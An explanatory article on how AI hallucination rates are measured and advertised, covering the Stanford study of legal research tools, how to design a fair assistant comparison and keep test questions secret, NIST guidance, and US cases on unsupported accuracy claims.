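A claim about hallucinations can lead to a dispute when it doesn't say what counts as a hallucination or which product it covers, as happened in 2024. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, were selling AI tools that look up legal documents before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that looking up documents reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

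Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, asked the tools 202 legal questions. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete replies.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete replies |
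|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. By that standard, the researchers point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every reply would also be free of hallucinations. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided.

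The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's own guides and articles. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that it had not built this product for researching statutes and cases, and that the researchers should have used AI-Assisted Research. The objection to the comparison was fair, but the researchers had asked for that product three times and the company had refused. Thomson Reuters says it provided access after seeing the study in the days before publication, while Magesh and colleagues say access came after they had released their first results.

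LexisNexis still advertised the disputed comparison. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* put the tool's rate of accurate answers at more than three times its rival's, while acknowledging that the researchers were limited in making a true head-to-head comparison. The ratio turned out to be about 1.5 when Lexis+ AI was compared with AI-Assisted Research.

In the retest, the product Thomson Reuters preferred, AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated about twice as often as the one it had objected to. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) gives length as one likely reason. AI-Assisted Research averaged 350 words per answer and Lexis+ AI 219, so AI-Assisted Research had more chances to make a mistake. If errors were spread evenly through the text, cutting its answers to 219 words would have lowered its hallucination rate from 33%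 to about 22%. On that rough estimate, length accounts for around two-thirds of the gap with Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters then announced that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The Stanford figure was 42%. Different questions could explain part of the difference. Magesh and colleagues chose challenging ones and don't present their result as the rate in everyday legal work, though the tools also hallucinated often on their general research questions. The definition of an error probably matters too. The company argued, in a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), that inaccuracies often appear alongside the right answer. The researchers counted such replies as hallucinations, but the company may have counted them as accurate. Without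 the company's questions and marks, a law firm couldn't tell how much of the 48-point difference came from each cause.

Thomson Reuters also wanted testers to set benchmarks and definitions "in partnership with those working in the industry", according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Developers are well placed to say which product suits a task, but letting them help define an error is riskier, since LexisNexis had already chosen a definition under which its product could hardly be found to make one.

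These results describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read the study with caution.

### A study from start to finish

Suppose a consumer group wants to run the housing test. Before asking any questions, it writes a plan that names the two apps, the main measure, the smallest lead that matters and the number of questions needed to detect it. The plan also covers outages, abstentions and what happens if a company updates its model halfway through. The group then registers the plan with a public archive so that nobody can change the measure after seeing the results. Magesh and colleagues registered their questions this way. They reworded a few during testing but marked which ones, and leaving those out made little difference to the results.

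The group sends the plan, without the questions, to both developers. A company that thinks the group has picked the wrong product or setting has to object then. Under this procedure, Stanford and Thomson Reuters would have had their argument before the test.

Next, the group draws 1,000 calls at random from the helpline's records, one per caller, and removes personal details. It keeps the easy questions, because callers ask those too. Two housing lawyers separately write reference answers and list the facts that an adequate reply must include. The list helps the group catch omissions, which made up 76.6% of harmful errors in NOHARM, a July 2026 test of medical assistants on 1,100 real clinical cases, according to Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence*.

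Testers use ordinary free accounts and type each question into a new chat in both apps within the same hour, because an API test might not match what callers would see. They save the full reply, its links, the time and any model name on the screen. The Stanford team typed its questions into the legal tools' own chat windows, but it tested AI-Assisted Research a month after the others because it got access late. It also noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during the study. The team tested GPT-4 for reference through the API, without search, and told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Testers can't use those results in place of ChatGPT's, because the instruction discouraged abstention.

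To measure consistency, the testers ask 200 of the questions, chosen at random, twice more on other days, which brings the total to 2,800 replies. Two lawyers who each spend ten minutes marking every reply would need about 930 hours between them, so marking is probably the largest cost.

Someone who won't do any marking removes the assistants' names, gives the replies the same layout and shuffles them. The two lawyers mark them separately, and a third settles disagreements. Afterwards the lawyers guess which assistant wrote each reply. If they are right much more than half the time, they could recognize the assistants by style, and the group has to report that. The group should also check that other people can apply the written rules without its help. In the Stanford study, a marker who had only the written rules re-marked 48 replies and agreed with the original verdict on 85.4%.

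Both developers then get two weeks to examine the replies marked wrong. If one of them shows that a reference answer is mistaken, the lawyers correct it and re-mark both assistants' replies to that question. But neither developer may ask for a second attempt. Lazarus reports that after Doximity came first in NOHARM, Daniel Nadler, chief executive of the rival medical search company OpenEvidence, argued that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. Whatever happened in NOHARM, the rule against second attempts is sound, because a developer that has seen the questions can prepare for them. If the test itself was faulty, the tester should rerun it for every assistant with new questions.

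Finally, the group publishes the plan, the replies, the marks and the developers' comments. It can then claim that A was more accurate than B for people who call this helpline and use the free apps. The claim may not hold for tenants who never call, because they may ask different questions.

### Keeping the questions secret

Every test question typed into an app reaches the developer's servers. If the developer trains on those questions, deliberately or by accident, later scores on the same test will be too high. An assistant that gets 75% of new questions right would score 80% on a test if its developer had trained it to answer a fifth of the questions perfectly.

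Magesh and colleagues withheld a random half of their questions from publication so that future models would not learn them from the web. The companies they tested could still train models on the withheld questions, because they had already received all 202.

Outside testers previously had to trust Google's contracts and its promise not to log their questions. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a technical solution, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google supplied a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the testers supplied their questions. Both went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that its material stayed private.

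The nonprofit OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains the procedure. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed how each side's confidential material was submitted, approved and run. One evaluation group, AVERI, tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unreleased questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions. Google saw neither the questions nor the replies. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 had used only public material.

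"Double-blind" means something different here than in medicine, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. The testers couldn't see Gemini's weights, but they knew they were testing Gemini. A grader who likes or dislikes Google could still be biased, so someone would also have to hide the assistants' names from graders.

The method also suits models better than assistants, because an assistant that searches the web has to send search terms out of the enclave, and those could reveal the question. For now, a tester of consumer apps can write new questions for each round and finish testing before the developer has time to train on them.

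### What official guidance asks for

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. The housing study would need more than this guidance, because people mark its replies.

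AI 800-3 is more directly useful for comparing assistants. NIST wants testers to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what assumptions they make. A ranking that gave intervals for generalized accuracy would already be better than most published ones.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) can help testers run a benchmark properly, but it excludes designing new tests and interpreting results. Testers must therefore decide for themselves what a score means for users.

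NIST is also starting to run tests itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program launched in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see in advance. The program begins with models that interpret images, so it won't soon show which assistant gives the best answers about housing law.

### One severe hallucination in 100,000

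In the United States, a company that advertises an error rate may have to defend it to the authorities. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for summarizing hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, according to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General's office announced in September 2024 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

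Pieces settled without paying any money, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). For five years, if the company advertises a figure like this, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor support it. Pieces denies wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the rate was true.

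A severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate. If the rate is per summary, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe hallucination to show it with 95% confidence. A clinician who spent five minutes checking each one would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could do the checking, but if it missed half of the severe errors, the measured rate would be half the true one.

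The unit used to calculate the error rate matters just as much. Pieces Technologies had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors in total. One per 100,000 sentences would mean about 2,700 if each summary had 50 sentences. The requirement to define the figure is therefore the most useful part of the settlement, and readers could reasonably expect the same of any company that publishes a hallucination rate.

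### What an advertiser must have first

Under the general US rule, set by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. Advertising without that basis is unfair and deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act, so a company can break the law even if its claim later proves true. If an advertisement uses words like "tests prove", the company must have at least the level of proof it advertises.

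How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the consequences of a false claim, how hard the claim is to test and what evidence experts would expect. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye, adds that tests should fit the specific claim and that their results should be statistically significant at the 95% level. An advertisement saying that assistant A scored highest on a named benchmark in November would need only that result and a statistically significant lead, but one calling A "the most accurate assistant" would need evidence about general use.

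No US ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decided whether one consumer assistant is more accurate than another. The closest is *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), in which the National Advertising Division, part of the advertising industry's system of self-regulation, reviewed Microsoft's claims about the version of Copilot it sells to businesses. The division doesn't require perfect evidence, but it looks for tests that match ordinary use and for figures no more precise than the data behind them.

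The National Advertising Division accepted Microsoft's claims that Copilot could summarize documents and draft text, based on demonstrations. It also accepted that limits on file size didn't need more prominent disclosure, because Microsoft's records showed that few users reached them. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that the division recommended changing or dropping some of the productivity claims. One of the claims under review was that up to 75% of users say they are more productive.

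Under the division's principle, a claim about a measurable result needs an objective test, even if the claim also describes users' impressions. By the same reasoning, a company could use reader votes to advertise that people prefer its assistant, but not that the assistant's answers are more often true.

Rivals can also sue over false advertising. Doximity and OpenEvidence, which both make assistants for doctors, are suing each other, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*. Doximity accuses OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims, and a judgment on this could show how much evidence an American court expects.
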